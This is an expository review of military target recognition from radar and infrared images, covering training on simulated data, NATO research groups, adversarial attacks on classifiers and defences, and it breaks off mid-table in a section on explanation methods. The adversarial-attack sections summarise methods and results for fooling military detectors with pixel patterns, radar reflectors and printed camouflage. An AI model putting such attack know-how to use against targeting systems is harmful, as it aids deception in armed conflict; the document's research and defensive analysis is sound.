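The SAMPLE dataset pairs each measured image with a simulated one. The public part has 806 pairs for training and 539 for testing, again for ten types of vehicle, five of which also appear in the usual MSTAR test. The developers started with computer models from the original MSTAR programme and corrected errors in them. They then used photographs and written records of the measurements to put hatches, doors and equipment in the same positions as on the real vehicles, checking details as small as the radar's wavelength of about 3 centimetres.

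In SAMPLE, each simulated vehicle stands exactly like the real one so that any remaining difference between the two images must come from the simulation's physics, the idealised surfaces or the background. This makes SAMPLE a good laboratory experiment but a poor guide to how well an army could recognise a vehicle it has never been able to inspect.

To see how much the two sets of images differed, the makers trained a network on the measured images and removed its final layer, which chooses the class. The remaining layers turned each image into a long list of numbers, which the makers reduced to a point on a two-dimensional map. Measured and simulated images of the same vehicle mostly formed neighbouring groups that only partly mixed. The makers considered this promising, but it is weak evidence of how accurate a classifier would be, because such maps can distort distances and the network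 had already learned to separate the measured images.

### How large the gap is

An ordinary network trained only on SAMPLE's simulated images classifies 64 per cent of the measured ones correctly. In 2021, Inkawhich and colleagues raised this to about 95 per cent without using any measured images in training. They added random noise to the simulated images and randomly switched off parts of the network during training, so that it could not depend on a few exact details. They also combined the predictions of several networks. Without combining predictions, their best method reached 91 per cent.

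This figure fell sharply after small changes to the test, though it had appeared to show that simulated images could replace measured ones. The makers of SAMPLE had shifted each measured image to put the vehicle in exactly the same position as in its simulated counterpart. This is impossible in operations, because choosing the right counterpart requires already knowing the vehicle type. Camus and colleagues went back to the unshifted images and added other variants of the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, and the best accuracy dropped from 91 to 49 per cent. Randomly shifting the vehicles during training raised it to 66 per cent.

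The same methods did even worse when the researchers trained networks on their own MOCEM images and tested them on the full range of MSTAR directions. The best network got only 27 per cent right, or 54 per cent with random shifts. All the networks had learned the simulated images well, so a developer with no measured images to test on would not have noticed the problem during training.

The researchers then built a better method step by step. A network trained with random shifts and simulated ground about as bright as that in MSTAR scored 43 per cent. When they made the ground much darker, it scored only 26 per cent. Domain randomisation raised accuracy to 50 per cent without requiring them to guess the right brightness. Adversarial training raised it to 67 per cent, although the test images contained no adversarial changes. A larger network brought it to 73 per cent, and averaging over several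 networks and several shifted copies of each test image raised it to 75 per cent.

Three years later, *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay et al., 2025) examined how much the choice of simulator matters. It compared MOCEM with Salsa, a newer simulator from the same company. Salsa sends out simulated rays, about one for each square millimetre, follows them through up to five bounces and adds up the echoes, rather than looking for particular shapes. The team used the same vehicle models, materials and training method for both, so they could attribute any difference in accuracy to the simulators.

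On the MSTAR test, networks trained on MOCEM's images scored 80.6 per cent, those trained on Salsa's scored 86.4 per cent, and those trained on both scored 87.9 per cent. The gap of almost six points between the simulators is large, given that both use much the same simplified physics. The gain from combining them is less certain. Networks trained on both gave about 50 more correct answers out of 3,203 than those trained on Salsa alone, and in the 2022 experiments chance in training alone produced a similar difference between the best and worst combinations of networks.

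All the networks in the table trained only on simulated images.

| Simulated training images | Measured test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SAMPLE, closely matched to the test vehicles | SAMPLE, vehicles aligned with their simulated twins | 91%, or about 95% with several networks combined |
| SAMPLE | SAMPLE, not aligned, with added variants | 49%, or 66% with random shifts in training |
| MOCEM (2022), with the existing methods | MSTAR, all directions | 27%, or 54% with random shifts in training |
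| MOCEM (2022), with the new method | MSTAR, all directions | 75% |
| MOCEM (2025) | MSTAR, all directions | 81% |
| Salsa (2025) | MSTAR, all directions | 86% |
| MOCEM and Salsa (2025) | MSTAR, all directions | 88% |

The 95 and 88 per cent results do not show that the older method is better, because the tests differ. They use different vehicles, and SAMPLE covers only directions between 10 and 80 degrees, less than a fifth of the full circle. This excludes views from straight ahead, behind and the side, where large flat surfaces can produce overwhelming echoes. Most importantly, the makers of SAMPLE knew how the test vehicles looked on the day, while the French team used whatever models it could download. For an army that wants to recognise foreign vehicles, the French team's 88 per cent under harder conditions is more relevant and probably more impressive.

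The comparison with measured training data also needs care, because networks trained on measured images of one variant of a vehicle can be less accurate on others. In 2022, Camus and colleagues trained networks on measured images of only one variant of the T-72. The networks recognised 93 per cent of new images of that variant, but only 72 per cent of images of the other variants. For the BMP-2, accuracy fell from 80 to 68 per cent. The networks they trained on simulations recognised 77 per cent of the T-72 images and 80 per cent of the BMP-2 images across all variants.

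This result suggests that the standard MSTAR score exaggerates the advantage of measured data. It does not prove that simulated images are better than real ones, because the networks trained on measured images used an older and simpler method, without domain randomisation or adversarial training, and the comparison covers only two types of vehicle.

### Generative models and the work of SET-283

If simulated images are not realistic enough, developers can try to make them look more like measured ones. The NATO task group SET-283, on target recognition in radar images, worked with several kinds of neural network. Convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image to detect local patterns, can classify targets. Generative adversarial networks and latent diffusion models can create training images or alter existing ones. The group also dealt with workflows for end users. Its accuracy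 results are hard to find on the open web, so the best public evidence on these methods comes from national research.

A *generative adversarial network* consists of two networks that train against each other. To improve simulated radar images, a generator G alters a simulated image s, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is a real measurement x. In the basic form, D tries to make the following quantity as large as possible and G tries to make it as small as possible:

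E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(s)))]

E stands for the average over many images. As training goes on, G learns to make changes that D cannot distinguish from real radar effects. The formula does not require the altered image to still show the same vehicle, so developers usually have to add a condition that preserves the vehicle's identity.

Two groups reached almost 95 per cent accuracy with images improved in this way, but another attempt to refine simulated images, using a different kind of network, reached only 55 per cent. All these methods need measured images to learn from. Camus and two colleagues also found in 2020 that the generator could not improve images of vehicle types missing from its training data. The method therefore helps least with unfamiliar foreign vehicles, for which the army most needs simulation.

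A *latent diffusion model* compresses images into a smaller set of numbers. During training, the developers add more and more noise to these numbers, and the model learns to remove it. It can then turn pure noise into a new image. It can also place a vehicle in an existing scene or change the weather in a picture. But it imitates its training images, whereas a radar simulator calculates echoes from a vehicle's shape. A generated radar image of a tank can look convincing even if it shows echoes that no tank of that type would produce.

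Users decide which mistakes are acceptable. In the 2025 experiments by Camus and colleagues, the networks labelled 20 per cent of the T-72 images as T-62, an older tank of similar size. Counting both as "main battle tank" raised the overall accuracy from 88 to 92 per cent. The 92 per cent figure is the right one for an analyst who wants to know whether tanks are approaching, but not for somebody who wants to identify the unit, because different units may have different tanks.

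### Compressive sensing and the work of SET-288

Another NATO group, SET-288, combined neural networks with *compressive sensing*, which reconstructs a signal from fewer measurements than ordinary methods require, and worked on shared datasets. The group may have grown out of a NATO exploratory team proposed for 2019. The team's proposal, *Integrating Compressive Sensing and Machine Learning Techniques for Radar Applications*, cited a growing need for higher resolution to detect small targets against complex backgrounds and to track several targets close together.

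The method works because most of a radar scene is dark. Suppose an image x has 1,000 pixels, only 20 of which are bright, and the radar takes 200 measurements y. If a matrix A describes how the scene produces the measurements, then y = Ax. This leaves 200 equations for 1,000 unknowns, and infinitely many images fit them. Compressive sensing chooses an image that fits the measurements and also has few bright pixels, usually by minimising:

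½‖y − Ax‖² + μ‖x‖₁

The first term measures how badly the image fits the measurements. The second adds up the brightness of all the pixels, and μ sets the balance between the two terms. A conventional program improves its estimate over perhaps hundreds of rounds. Developers can replace these rounds with a few layers of a neural network, which learns from examples to take larger and better steps.

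Using a neural network to reconstruct images can make the calculation much faster, but it adds another way for differences between simulated and real data to cause errors. If the network learned from simulated scenes, it may add a detail that was common in the simulations but absent from the real scene. A classifier would then receive an image that looks sharp but contains an error. Shared datasets help detect such errors because different laboratories can run their methods on the same measurements and see whether the detail appears in every reconstruction.

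### Infrared trials and simulated operations

Infrared cameras record heat, so a simulator has to calculate temperatures as well as shapes. The same vehicle looks different after an hour in the sun, in the rain or with its engine running. Even so, simulation can work very well for some infrared tasks. In *Deep learning for automatic target recognition*, Westlake, Volonakis and colleagues (2020) used a network trained without any real infrared images to find ships in real ones. They reported an average precision of 99 per cent, which means very few false alarms, and a recall of 93 per cent, the share of ships that the network found. A warm ship against a fairly uniform sea is probably easier to detect than a tank among trees and buildings.

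The Modelling and Simulation Group's MSG-181 paired a field trial with a virtual trial in infrared. Researchers can use such a pair to compare the camera's images with simulated images of the same scene and look for the cause of any difference. For example, if a vehicle's tracks are bright in the real image but dark in the simulated one, the simulator may not account for heat from friction. Running both trials doesn't mean that their images matched, and a match on a dry summer day would not show that the simulator also works in snow.

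Researchers in MSG-189 and in the System Analysis and Studies panel's work on reinforcement learning simulated military operations instead of sensor images. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for their results, and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring the largest total reward. An air defence program might receive one point for each aircraft it protects and lose a tenth of a point for each missile it fires. It can practise the same battle a million times in a simulation, whereas an army could hold only a few such exercises.

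A planning program trained in a simulation learns the simulation's rules, including its mistakes. If simulated fuel lorries never break down, the program may find a plan that depends on every lorry arriving on time. HFM-220's simulated air-combat opponents had a similar weakness. Radar researchers can test their networks on the measured data in MSTAR, but there is no equivalent dataset from real wars for testing plans. These experiments can show that a program finds good plans within a simulation, and perhaps give human planners ideas, but they are much weaker evidence that a plan would work in a real operation.

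### Training on simulated data and verifying with it

A simulator can be good enough for training but not for verification. Developers who train on flawed simulated images will see accuracy drop when they test on measured ones, but they will miss the flaw if the final test also uses simulated images.

The simulated ground in SAMPLE is flat, evenly rough and empty. The SAMPLE paper notes that real ground has slopes, rocks, plants and different kinds of soil, and that real vehicles have dents and dirt. A classifier may fail when a vehicle stands next to a wall, because the radar pulse bounces between the two. A simulator without walls cannot reveal this failure, however many test images it produces.

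A larger test does not solve the problem. Say that a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time in the conditions a simulator can represent, but only 50 per cent of the time when some missing effect occurs. If the effect occurs in 20 per cent of real images, the true accuracy is:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.86, or 86 per cent

The simulated test will indicate 95 per cent however many images it contains. More images only make the wrong figure more precise.

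Simulation is the only practical way to change one thing at a time, such as a tank's turret angle, across thousands of images. Failures in simulation are more informative than successes. If a classifier stops recognising a tank when the simulated turret turns by 30 degrees, testers know what to try with a real tank, but a pass shows only that the classifier can handle the effects included in the simulator. The same limit applies to attacks on radar classifiers, because researchers often test these on simulated or digitally altered images.

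Developers answer this objection in several ways, such as testing whether a classifier trained on images from one simulator also works on images from another. This can reveal that the classifier depends on a peculiarity of the first simulator, but it cannot expose an omission that both simulators share. The two French simulators share many omissions. For example, neither simulated the bending of radar waves around edges in the 2025 experiments, although MOCEM has an option for it.

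A stronger reply is to validate the simulator on measured samples. Visual inspection is not enough, since the French team found it hard to tell simulated images from measured ones by eye, yet its best networks misclassified 12 per cent of the MSTAR images. Camus and colleagues therefore judge a simulator by how accurately a network trained on its images classifies measured ones. This directly tests what the user cares about, but it doesn't show which part of the simulator is at fault. Developers can narrow down the cause by looking at the results for each vehicle and direction.

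The French team also ran a blind test, in which the people who produced the simulated images and trained the networks had never seen the measured images. The vehicles, the radar and the viewing angles all differed from those in MSTAR. The team reports similar results but gives no figures. A published blind test with figures would be among the most useful evidence, because researchers have worked with MSTAR for so long that they may have unknowingly adapted their methods to it.

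An army can train a classifier on the few measured images it has. In 2017, Malmgren-Hansen and colleagues trained one first on many simulated images and then on a smaller set of measured ones. This is a form of transfer learning, which *Improving SAR ATR Using Synthetic Data via Transfer Learning*, by Raeker, Hill and colleagues, also applies to radar target recognition. Camus and colleagues think measured images are more useful for adjusting the simulator and checking the finished classifier. Training on some of the measured images is probably the better choice if they show the vehicles the army needs to recognise. If they show only the army's own vehicles, they can still help to correct how the simulator treats materials and ground.

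Such a correction only partly carries over to foreign vehicles. Measurements of a French tank can confirm that a simulator calculates echoes from steel corners correctly, but not that the computer model of a Russian tank has its corners in the right places. The army needs to keep some measured images out of both training and tuning the simulator, because good results on images the simulator was tuned to match don't count as an independent test.

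## Experiments with adversarial attacks on target recognition

An enemy can deliberately search for the input that most harms a classifier's performance, so accuracy on ordinary test images does not show how well the classifier will withstand an attack. National laboratories and universities have attacked recognition systems to test this, and in several tests accuracy fell almost to zero. Nearly all of these attacks changed image files, and it is much less certain whether an army could achieve the same effect with objects on the ground.

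### Robust accuracy

*Robust accuracy* is accuracy under the worst allowed change to each input. For n test images xᵢ with true classes yᵢ, the robust accuracy of a classifier f is:

(1/n) Σ min 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ], where the minimum covers every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The term 1[…] equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an image counts only if the classifier gets it right under every allowed change. The limit ε can apply to each pixel separately, written L∞. With ε = 8/255, no pixel in an image with 256 brightness levels may change by more than eight levels. Another common measure, L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it allows a large change to one pixel or tiny changes to all of them.

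Testing with an attack program, which searches for harmful changes, gives only an upper limit, because a better search might cause more errors. A mathematical proof gives a lower limit:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attacks tried

Combining clean and attacked inputs in one average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a classifier is right on 95 per cent of clean inputs and 20 per cent of attacked ones, and the enemy attacks one input in ten. The overall accuracy is:

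0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875, or 87.5 per cent

A buyer who requires 85 per cent accuracy would accept this classifier. But it may misclassify four out of five of the most important objects, because the enemy will probably protect its missile launchers and not its lorries.

The average can also favour the wrong product. Suppose a competitor is right on 88 per cent of clean inputs and 70 per cent of attacked ones. If one input in ten is attacked, it scores 86.2 per cent overall, which is slightly worse. But it scores better overall if the enemy attacks more than about 12 per cent of inputs, and the enemy chooses that share. Testers therefore need to report clean and attacked accuracy separately.

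### What the attacker knows, and when the attack comes

A measurement of accuracy under attack applies only to a particular *threat model*, which describes what the attacker knows, what they can change, and when. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model and typically builds a substitute, hoping that whatever fools the substitute will also fool the original. Most real attackers would probably have partial knowledge.

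In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured how much this knowledge helps. They carried out this national study at RAND, a US research institute, for the US Department of Defense. Their test model was a small network that sorted everyday photographs into ten classes with 73 per cent accuracy.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
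|---|---|
| Everything about the model | 8% |
| Training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The network's design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

The RAND team advises armed forces to keep their training data and model details secret. In this test, complete secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy, and the classifier was still wrong more than four times in five. Blurring the attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor preserved another two points. The team warns that results will vary from case to case, and a small network for photographs is weak evidence of how a military system would perform.

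Attackers can also poison a model during training by planting false examples, such as the mislabelled missile recordings that worried de Marchi and colleagues, or use *evasion*, which means changing the input to a finished model. *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a review by Brink, van Stijn and colleagues from the Dutch research organisation TNO, also includes attacks that copy a model by observing its answers. A good copy gives an outsider much of the knowledge needed for a white-box attack. Most published experiments on target recognition study evasion.

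### A Dutch test on vehicle videos

NATO's IST-190 symposium on hybrid military operations included a paper on adversarial machine learning in the hybrid battlespace, but the most detailed public measurements come from national research. One of the clearest examples is a 2024 paper from TNO, which takes part in STO work. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, by van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, describes an attack on YOLOv3, a widely used 2018 program that finds objects in images and draws a box around each.

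The team used a US collection of videos of nine vehicles, seven of them Soviet-designed military types. Each vehicle drives in a circle 100 metres across, 1,000 to 4,500 metres from the cameras. The team trained separate detectors for daytime visible-light, daytime infrared and night-time infrared video.

The researchers had full access to a detector and used it to calculate a single faint pattern intended to make the detector find nothing. They laid this pattern over every frame. They measured accuracy as mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a detector finds more vehicles, places the boxes more accurately and raises fewer false alarms.

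On daytime infrared, an attack limited to changes of 4/255 lowered the score from 0.59 to 0.39, while one limited to 8/255 lowered it to 0.03. The team chose 8/255 because the pattern was still hard to see, although a trained operator might notice it.

The researchers then calculated patterns from only two vehicles, the BMP-2 and a civilian SUV, and tested them on the other seven.

| Video | Score before the attack | Score after the attack |
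|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Infrared, night | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Visible light, day | 0.70 | 0.19 |

A pattern calculated only from vehicles at 1,500 metres also worked at other distances, lowering the average score from 0.55 to 0.07. The abstract reports a median reduction across distances of more than 95 per cent, but the detailed results show about 90 per cent. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, so the detector failed because of this particular pattern, not the slight loss of picture quality.

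The attack carried over poorly from one sensor to another. The pattern from daytime infrared reduced the score by 39 per cent on night-time infrared and by 29 per cent on visible light. The pattern from visible light reduced it by only 7 per cent on daytime infrared and 2 per cent on night-time infrared. An attacker who does not know which camera the enemy uses may therefore achieve little with this method.

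Even without an attack, the score at 4,500 metres was only 0.10, so a fall to zero there means little. The team also measured accuracy on all frames of the videos, which probably included frames that the detector had trained on. Van Lier and colleagues say they don't know how well the pattern would work against more accurate modern detectors. They add that it cannot be used against systems without deep learning, such as programs that detect moving objects.

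The attacker has to get into the camera or its data stream to add the pattern. The team considers this unlikely because military systems have several layers of security, but thinks the consequences could be severe.

### Attacks on radar classifiers

Radar classifiers are just as easy to fool when an attacker can change the image file. In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a network on 500 images from MSTAR, the US collection of vehicle radar images. The network classified 90 per cent of the clean images correctly. Under a strong attack that could change every pixel slightly, it classified 44 per cent correctly at the smallest limit on the change to each pixel, and none at five times that limit. This was national research at the University of Arizona, outside NATO's programme.

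The team also tried attacks that imitate *scatterers*, the points on an object that return a strong echo. One false scatterer lowered accuracy to 59 per cent, and three lowered it to 31 per cent. These changes look more like something a metal object could cause, but the researchers still made them by editing the image file.

### From a changed image to a physical object

A program can change any pixel in a file, whereas an enemy on the ground can only change the echoes that reach the radar. Let s be the echoes from the original scene and F the processing that turns echoes into an image. F produces a strength and a phase for each pixel, and the picture shows only the strength, |F(s)|. If a metal reflector adds the echoes r, the change in the picture is roughly:

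δ = |F(s) + F(r)| − |F(s)|

The formula leaves out shadows and echoes that bounce between the reflector and the vehicle, but it shows how little freedom an attacker with a reflector has. Someone who edits the image file can choose every pixel of δ independently, whereas a reflector brightens a small patch, often with faint streaks around it, and the patch changes with the radar's direction. Darkening a chosen pixel is harder because the reflector's echo has to cancel the existing one, so the reflector's distance from the radar must be right to within a fraction of a wavelength.

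*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) points out that an image can stay within a strict limit on pixel changes and still break the physical laws of radar imaging. Attacks on image files may therefore exaggerate what an enemy can do. They can also understate it, because a reflector can make one spot far brighter than the limit allows. A classifier's accuracy under small pixel changes may thus be higher or lower than its accuracy against reflectors.

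Researchers have made their attacks more physically realistic in several ways. For example, *Adversarial ML Radar Literature* (Majumder, 2024) describes a US experiment that altered the recorded radar signal before the image was formed, and another that altered finished MSTAR images. Altering the signal ensures that the radar's processing could produce the resulting image, but not that a real object could cause it.

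The RAND team simulated the echo of a corner reflector about 30 centimetres wide and added it to the centre of MSTAR vehicles in larger scenes. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32 per cent. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no measurable effect.

Earlier attacks required the enemy to know the radar's direction and aim the reflectors perfectly. Lemeire and colleagues, at Adelaide University in Australia, removed this requirement by simulating the echoes from many directions and looking for reflector arrangements that work across them. Four reflectors on and around the target fooled one common radar classifier 69 per cent of the time, although the attacker still had full access to the classifier.

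All of these results come from simulations. Lemeire and colleagues found no published physical demonstration of such an attack on radar recognition. Attacks that use jamming, in which the enemy transmits its own signals, were at a similar stage in 2026. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) designed a change that matches what a jammer could produce, but they claim only a strong potential for physical use.

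### Defences and their cost in clean accuracy

**Adversarial training** is the most studied defence. Developers choose the model's internal numbers θ to make its average error small even after the worst change the attack program can find:

minimise over θ: E[max L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ)], where the maximum covers ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L measures how wrong the answer is, and E is the average over the training images. Brink and colleagues consider choosing which attacks to train on the main difficulty, because nobody knows all the attacks a model will encounter. Developers should repeat the training as new attacks appear.

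Greater robustness usually means losing some accuracy on clean images, according to *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022). In the French experiments with simulated radar images, however, adversarial training raised accuracy on unaltered measured images. Adversarial training may do more good than harm when the training images already differ from the real ones.

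Retraining also worked in the RAND radar test. After the team added vehicles with reflectors to the training data, the detector scored 56 per cent on such vehicles, almost as much as the original detector had scored on vehicles without reflectors. But the reflector was again at the centre of the vehicle, so the test does not show whether an enemy could defeat the new detector by moving the reflector.

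**Input checks** are meant to remove or detect a harmful change before it reaches the model. One method reduces the number of brightness levels and smooths small differences between pixels. If the model's output changes after this treatment, the system can warn the operator. The faint pattern in the Dutch test might also be detectable from the fine detail it adds, which a camera lens would normally blur and which makes compressed files larger.

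Such treatment can also remove details that the classifier needs. The RAND team tested an extreme version that shuffled the pixels in a way the attacker could not easily copy. The shuffling made the attacks much less effective but reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 20 per cent. Other defences only hide the calculations that an attack program uses to find a harmful change. Brink and colleagues do not consider them useful against white-box attacks, because researchers have found ways around them.

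**Ensembles** combine several models, so an attacker has to fool most of them at once. This works poorly if the models are similar, since changes that fool one often fool the others. Splitting the training data between models can also make each one easier to fool. When the RAND team divided its data among three models to keep two in reserve, each was right on only 10 to 12 per cent of attacked images, compared with 18 per cent for one model trained on all the data.

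Combining different sensors is more promising. The Dutch pattern for visible light hardly affected the infrared detectors, and paint that disrupts recognition by a camera may not affect a radar. But a simple vote between sensors can fail even without an attack. The RAND report describes the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software reclassified her at least six times in under six seconds and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. A combined system needs to keep track of an object even while its sensors give conflicting classifications.

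**Certified bounds** are the only one of these defences that comes with a proof. The usual method, *randomised smoothing*, makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and lets the classifier vote. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the leading class wins a share p₁ of the votes and the next class a share p₂. According to *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020), no change with an L2 size below R can alter the result:

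R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, let brightness run from 0 to 1 and let σ be 0.25. If "tank" wins 90 per cent of the votes and "truck" 10 per cent, R is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32. In practice the system estimates the shares from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

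A radius of 0.32 is small. If the change is spread evenly over an image of 64 by 64 pixels, each pixel can change by about 0.005, or slightly more than one brightness level out of 255. The 8/255 change in the Dutch test, applied to every pixel of such an image, would be far outside the guarantee, with an L2 size of about 2. A reflector that turns one black pixel white is also far outside it, with an L2 size of 1.

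Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a trade-off between radius and accuracy on standard photograph collections. With little noise, they could certify small radii at high accuracy but no large ones. Adding noise let them certify larger radii but lowered accuracy, because noisier images are harder to classify.

Smoothing can have extreme drawbacks on radar images. Brignac and colleagues compared it with their own method, which uses a generative model to produce images of the vehicle from ten other radar viewing directions. The classifier labels each image, and the method uses the majority label.

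| Attack on MSTAR images | No defence | Smoothing, σ = 0.002 | Smoothing, σ = 0.01 | Vote over ten views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99% | 29% | 95% |
| Pixel changes, smallest limit | 44% | 60% | 24% | 95% |
| Pixel changes, five times that limit | 0% | 0% | 11% | 94% |
| One added scatterer | 59% | 63% | 14% | 91% |
| Three added scatterers | 31% | 28% | 7% | 86% |

The smaller amount of noise did not reduce accuracy on clean images but gave almost no protection against the stronger attacks. The larger amount made the classifier nearly useless. This result probably overstates how much smoothing reduces accuracy, because developers who intend to use smoothing normally train the classifier on noisy images so that it can handle them.

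Voting over generated views looks much better and does not reduce accuracy on clean images. However, it comes without a proof, and the attacks appear to target only the classifier. An enemy who knew about the defence could also try to fool the view generator. The generator needs training images of each type of vehicle, which armies often lack for foreign vehicles.

### The dispute over operational importance

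Some defence specialists consider these attacks a serious danger. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-accredited institute in Germany, a military opponent has the time, energy and ability to carry them out, whereas civilian users can hope that nobody will bother. Armies also particularly want to send autonomous machines into enemy-controlled areas, where the opponent can most easily change the surroundings. RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, saw a vast gap between the attacks and the measures against them.

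The RAND team reached the opposite conclusion about attacks that hide objects, partly because of a field trial. A drone filmed a Jeep with printed patterns attached to it as it drove through desert and scrub. The team had designed the patterns with full knowledge of three detectors, and in digital tests the patterns reduced detection to almost zero. The printed versions disrupted detection only when the drone flew low. Above about 100 feet (30 metres), the camera could not capture them clearly enough for them to work.

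From this, Zhang and colleagues estimated that an army would need patterns at least the size of football fields to deceive distant aircraft. The estimate may be too high. A surveillance camera with a longer lens magnifies both the pattern and the vehicle, so the number of pixels on the target matters more than the altitude. The trial also used only one vehicle, and two of the three detectors were not designed for the desert.

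The team adds that a moving vehicle would be hard to hide even if the attack worked on 99 per cent of video frames, because the detector would still find it once every 3.3 seconds. This interval is calculated from a rate of 30 frames per second, not measured. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, however, so the attack's failures probably come in clusters. The vehicle could stay hidden for much longer than 3.3 seconds and then be detected in several frames in a row.

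*Adversarial AI* (Hinton, 2023), published by the Alan Turing Institute, brought these doubts to a wider audience. Hinton, a British Army officer and then a visiting fellow at the defence institute RUSI, imagines an analyst who misses a squadron of fighter aircraft because coloured patches hide them from the software. He then explains why hiding aircraft this way would be difficult. Most researchers had pasted patches onto still pictures, whereas a real sensor flies past its target and records it from many angles. He thinks the method suits stationary objects better than moving ones.

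Hinton is less dismissive of adversarial attacks than his subtitle, "Coming of age or overhyped?", might suggest. He mentions a small sticker that made a Tesla read a 35 mph speed limit as 85 mph, and warns that a specialised attack can overcome any defence. But his article does not add independent evidence to the sceptical case. Two of its most striking figures, the football fields and the 3.3 seconds, match the RAND report and so come from the same drone trial and calculation.

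The sceptics also argue that an enemy who can alter images inside a military network has easier ways to cause harm. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) likewise describes ordinary cyber attacks on AI systems as often more practical than mathematically designed changes to inputs. This is convincing if the enemy wants to shut the system down. But if the enemy wants the system to keep running and miss certain vehicles, a faint pattern may be more useful because it can go unnoticed for longer. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) advises the US Air Force to treat strong cyber defence as the first protection and also to attack the AI component during testing, which both sides can accept.

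The RAND team considers radar reflectors a poor way to hide, because bright spots attract attention and may prompt the enemy to send a camera. That argument depends on someone having time to look, and it does not apply to decoys, which are meant to attract attention and which the study left out. A flight trial with real reflectors, an unfamiliar classifier and a radar approaching from an unannounced direction would do more to settle the matter than another simulation. Armed forces may have run such trials in secret, but Lemeire and colleagues knew of none in the open literature.

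## Methods for explaining a model's output, and tests of whether the explanations are right

A classifier can give the right answer for a bad reason, for example because it recognises the field a tank stands in rather than the tank. Researchers have several methods for finding out why a model gave an answer, but these methods can give different explanations for the same image. Some also produce convincing pictures that have little to do with the model's calculations, so explanations need testing as much as the model does.

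The main methods are easiest to compare on a single image, here a hypothetical radar image of a tank in a field. The hull and turret appear bright, the ground is grey, and there is a black shadow where the tank blocked the radar pulses. A network that distinguishes tanks from trucks gives "tank" a score of 0.9.

### Readable models and explanations computed afterwards

Some programs need no separate explanation because people can read their rules. One such program might measure the object's length from its echoes and work out its height from its shadow. On flat ground, the height is:

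height = shadow length × tan(downward angle of the radar)

At a downward angle of 15 degrees, an object that casts a 9-metre shadow is about 2.4 metres tall. The program could then label every object more than 6 metres long and less than 2.5 metres tall as a tank. An analyst who doubts the answer can check the two measurements and the rule.

Programs that are readable in this way are usually less accurate. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, note that programs built on well-understood image features tend to classify radar images less accurately than deep networks. A developer can compromise by training a network to detect parts, such as a gun barrel, and writing a readable rule that combines the detections, but the rule does not explain why the network detected a barrel.

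A deep network has no readable rules, only millions of internal numbers, so researchers compute an explanation after the fact, usually with a second program. Unlike a readable rule, which is the calculation itself, this explanation only approximates the calculation, and it can be wrong even when the network's answer is right.

### Five ways to explain the label "tank"

A *saliency map* colours each pixel according to its influence on the answer. In the simplest version, the value for pixel i is:

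Mᵢ = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|

Here f(x) is the "tank" score for image x, and the derivative measures how much the score changes when the pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. Because the map shows only the effect of small changes, it will show the turret as unimportant if the turret's echo is so strong that weakening it slightly makes no difference, even though removing the echo altogether might change the label to "truck". Other versions avoid this problem by covering one part of the image at a time and measuring the drop in the score.

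Even a correct heatmap shows only which parts of an image the network used, not how it used them. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) describes two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog, published by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. The heatmap of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks very similar to the one for "transverse flute".

A *local surrogate* is a simple model that imitates the network for images close to the original. The best-known method, LIME, might divide the tank image into 50 patches and produce 1,000 copies, each with a different random selection of patches covered. It records the network's score for each copy z and fits a weighted sum g that minimises:

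Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

The factor π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original. If the turret's patch has a weight of 0.3 in the finished sum, uncovering it adds about 0.3 to the score. But a weighted sum cannot represent every rule. If seeing either the turret or the hull is enough for the network, the sum divides the credit between them and does not show that the network needs only one. A second run with different random copies may also pick out different patches.

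*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payment fairly among players who earned it together. In an image, the players are pixels or larger areas, and the payment is the change in the score. The share of area i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of areas other than i, n is the number of areas, and v(S) is the score when the network is given only the areas in S. The formula gives the average amount that area i adds to the score over all possible orders of uncovering the areas.

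Take three areas: the tank, its shadow and the ground. Suppose that uncovering the shadow never changes the score, and that the other combinations give these results:

| Visible areas | Score for "tank" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Tank | 0.6 |
| Ground | 0.7 |
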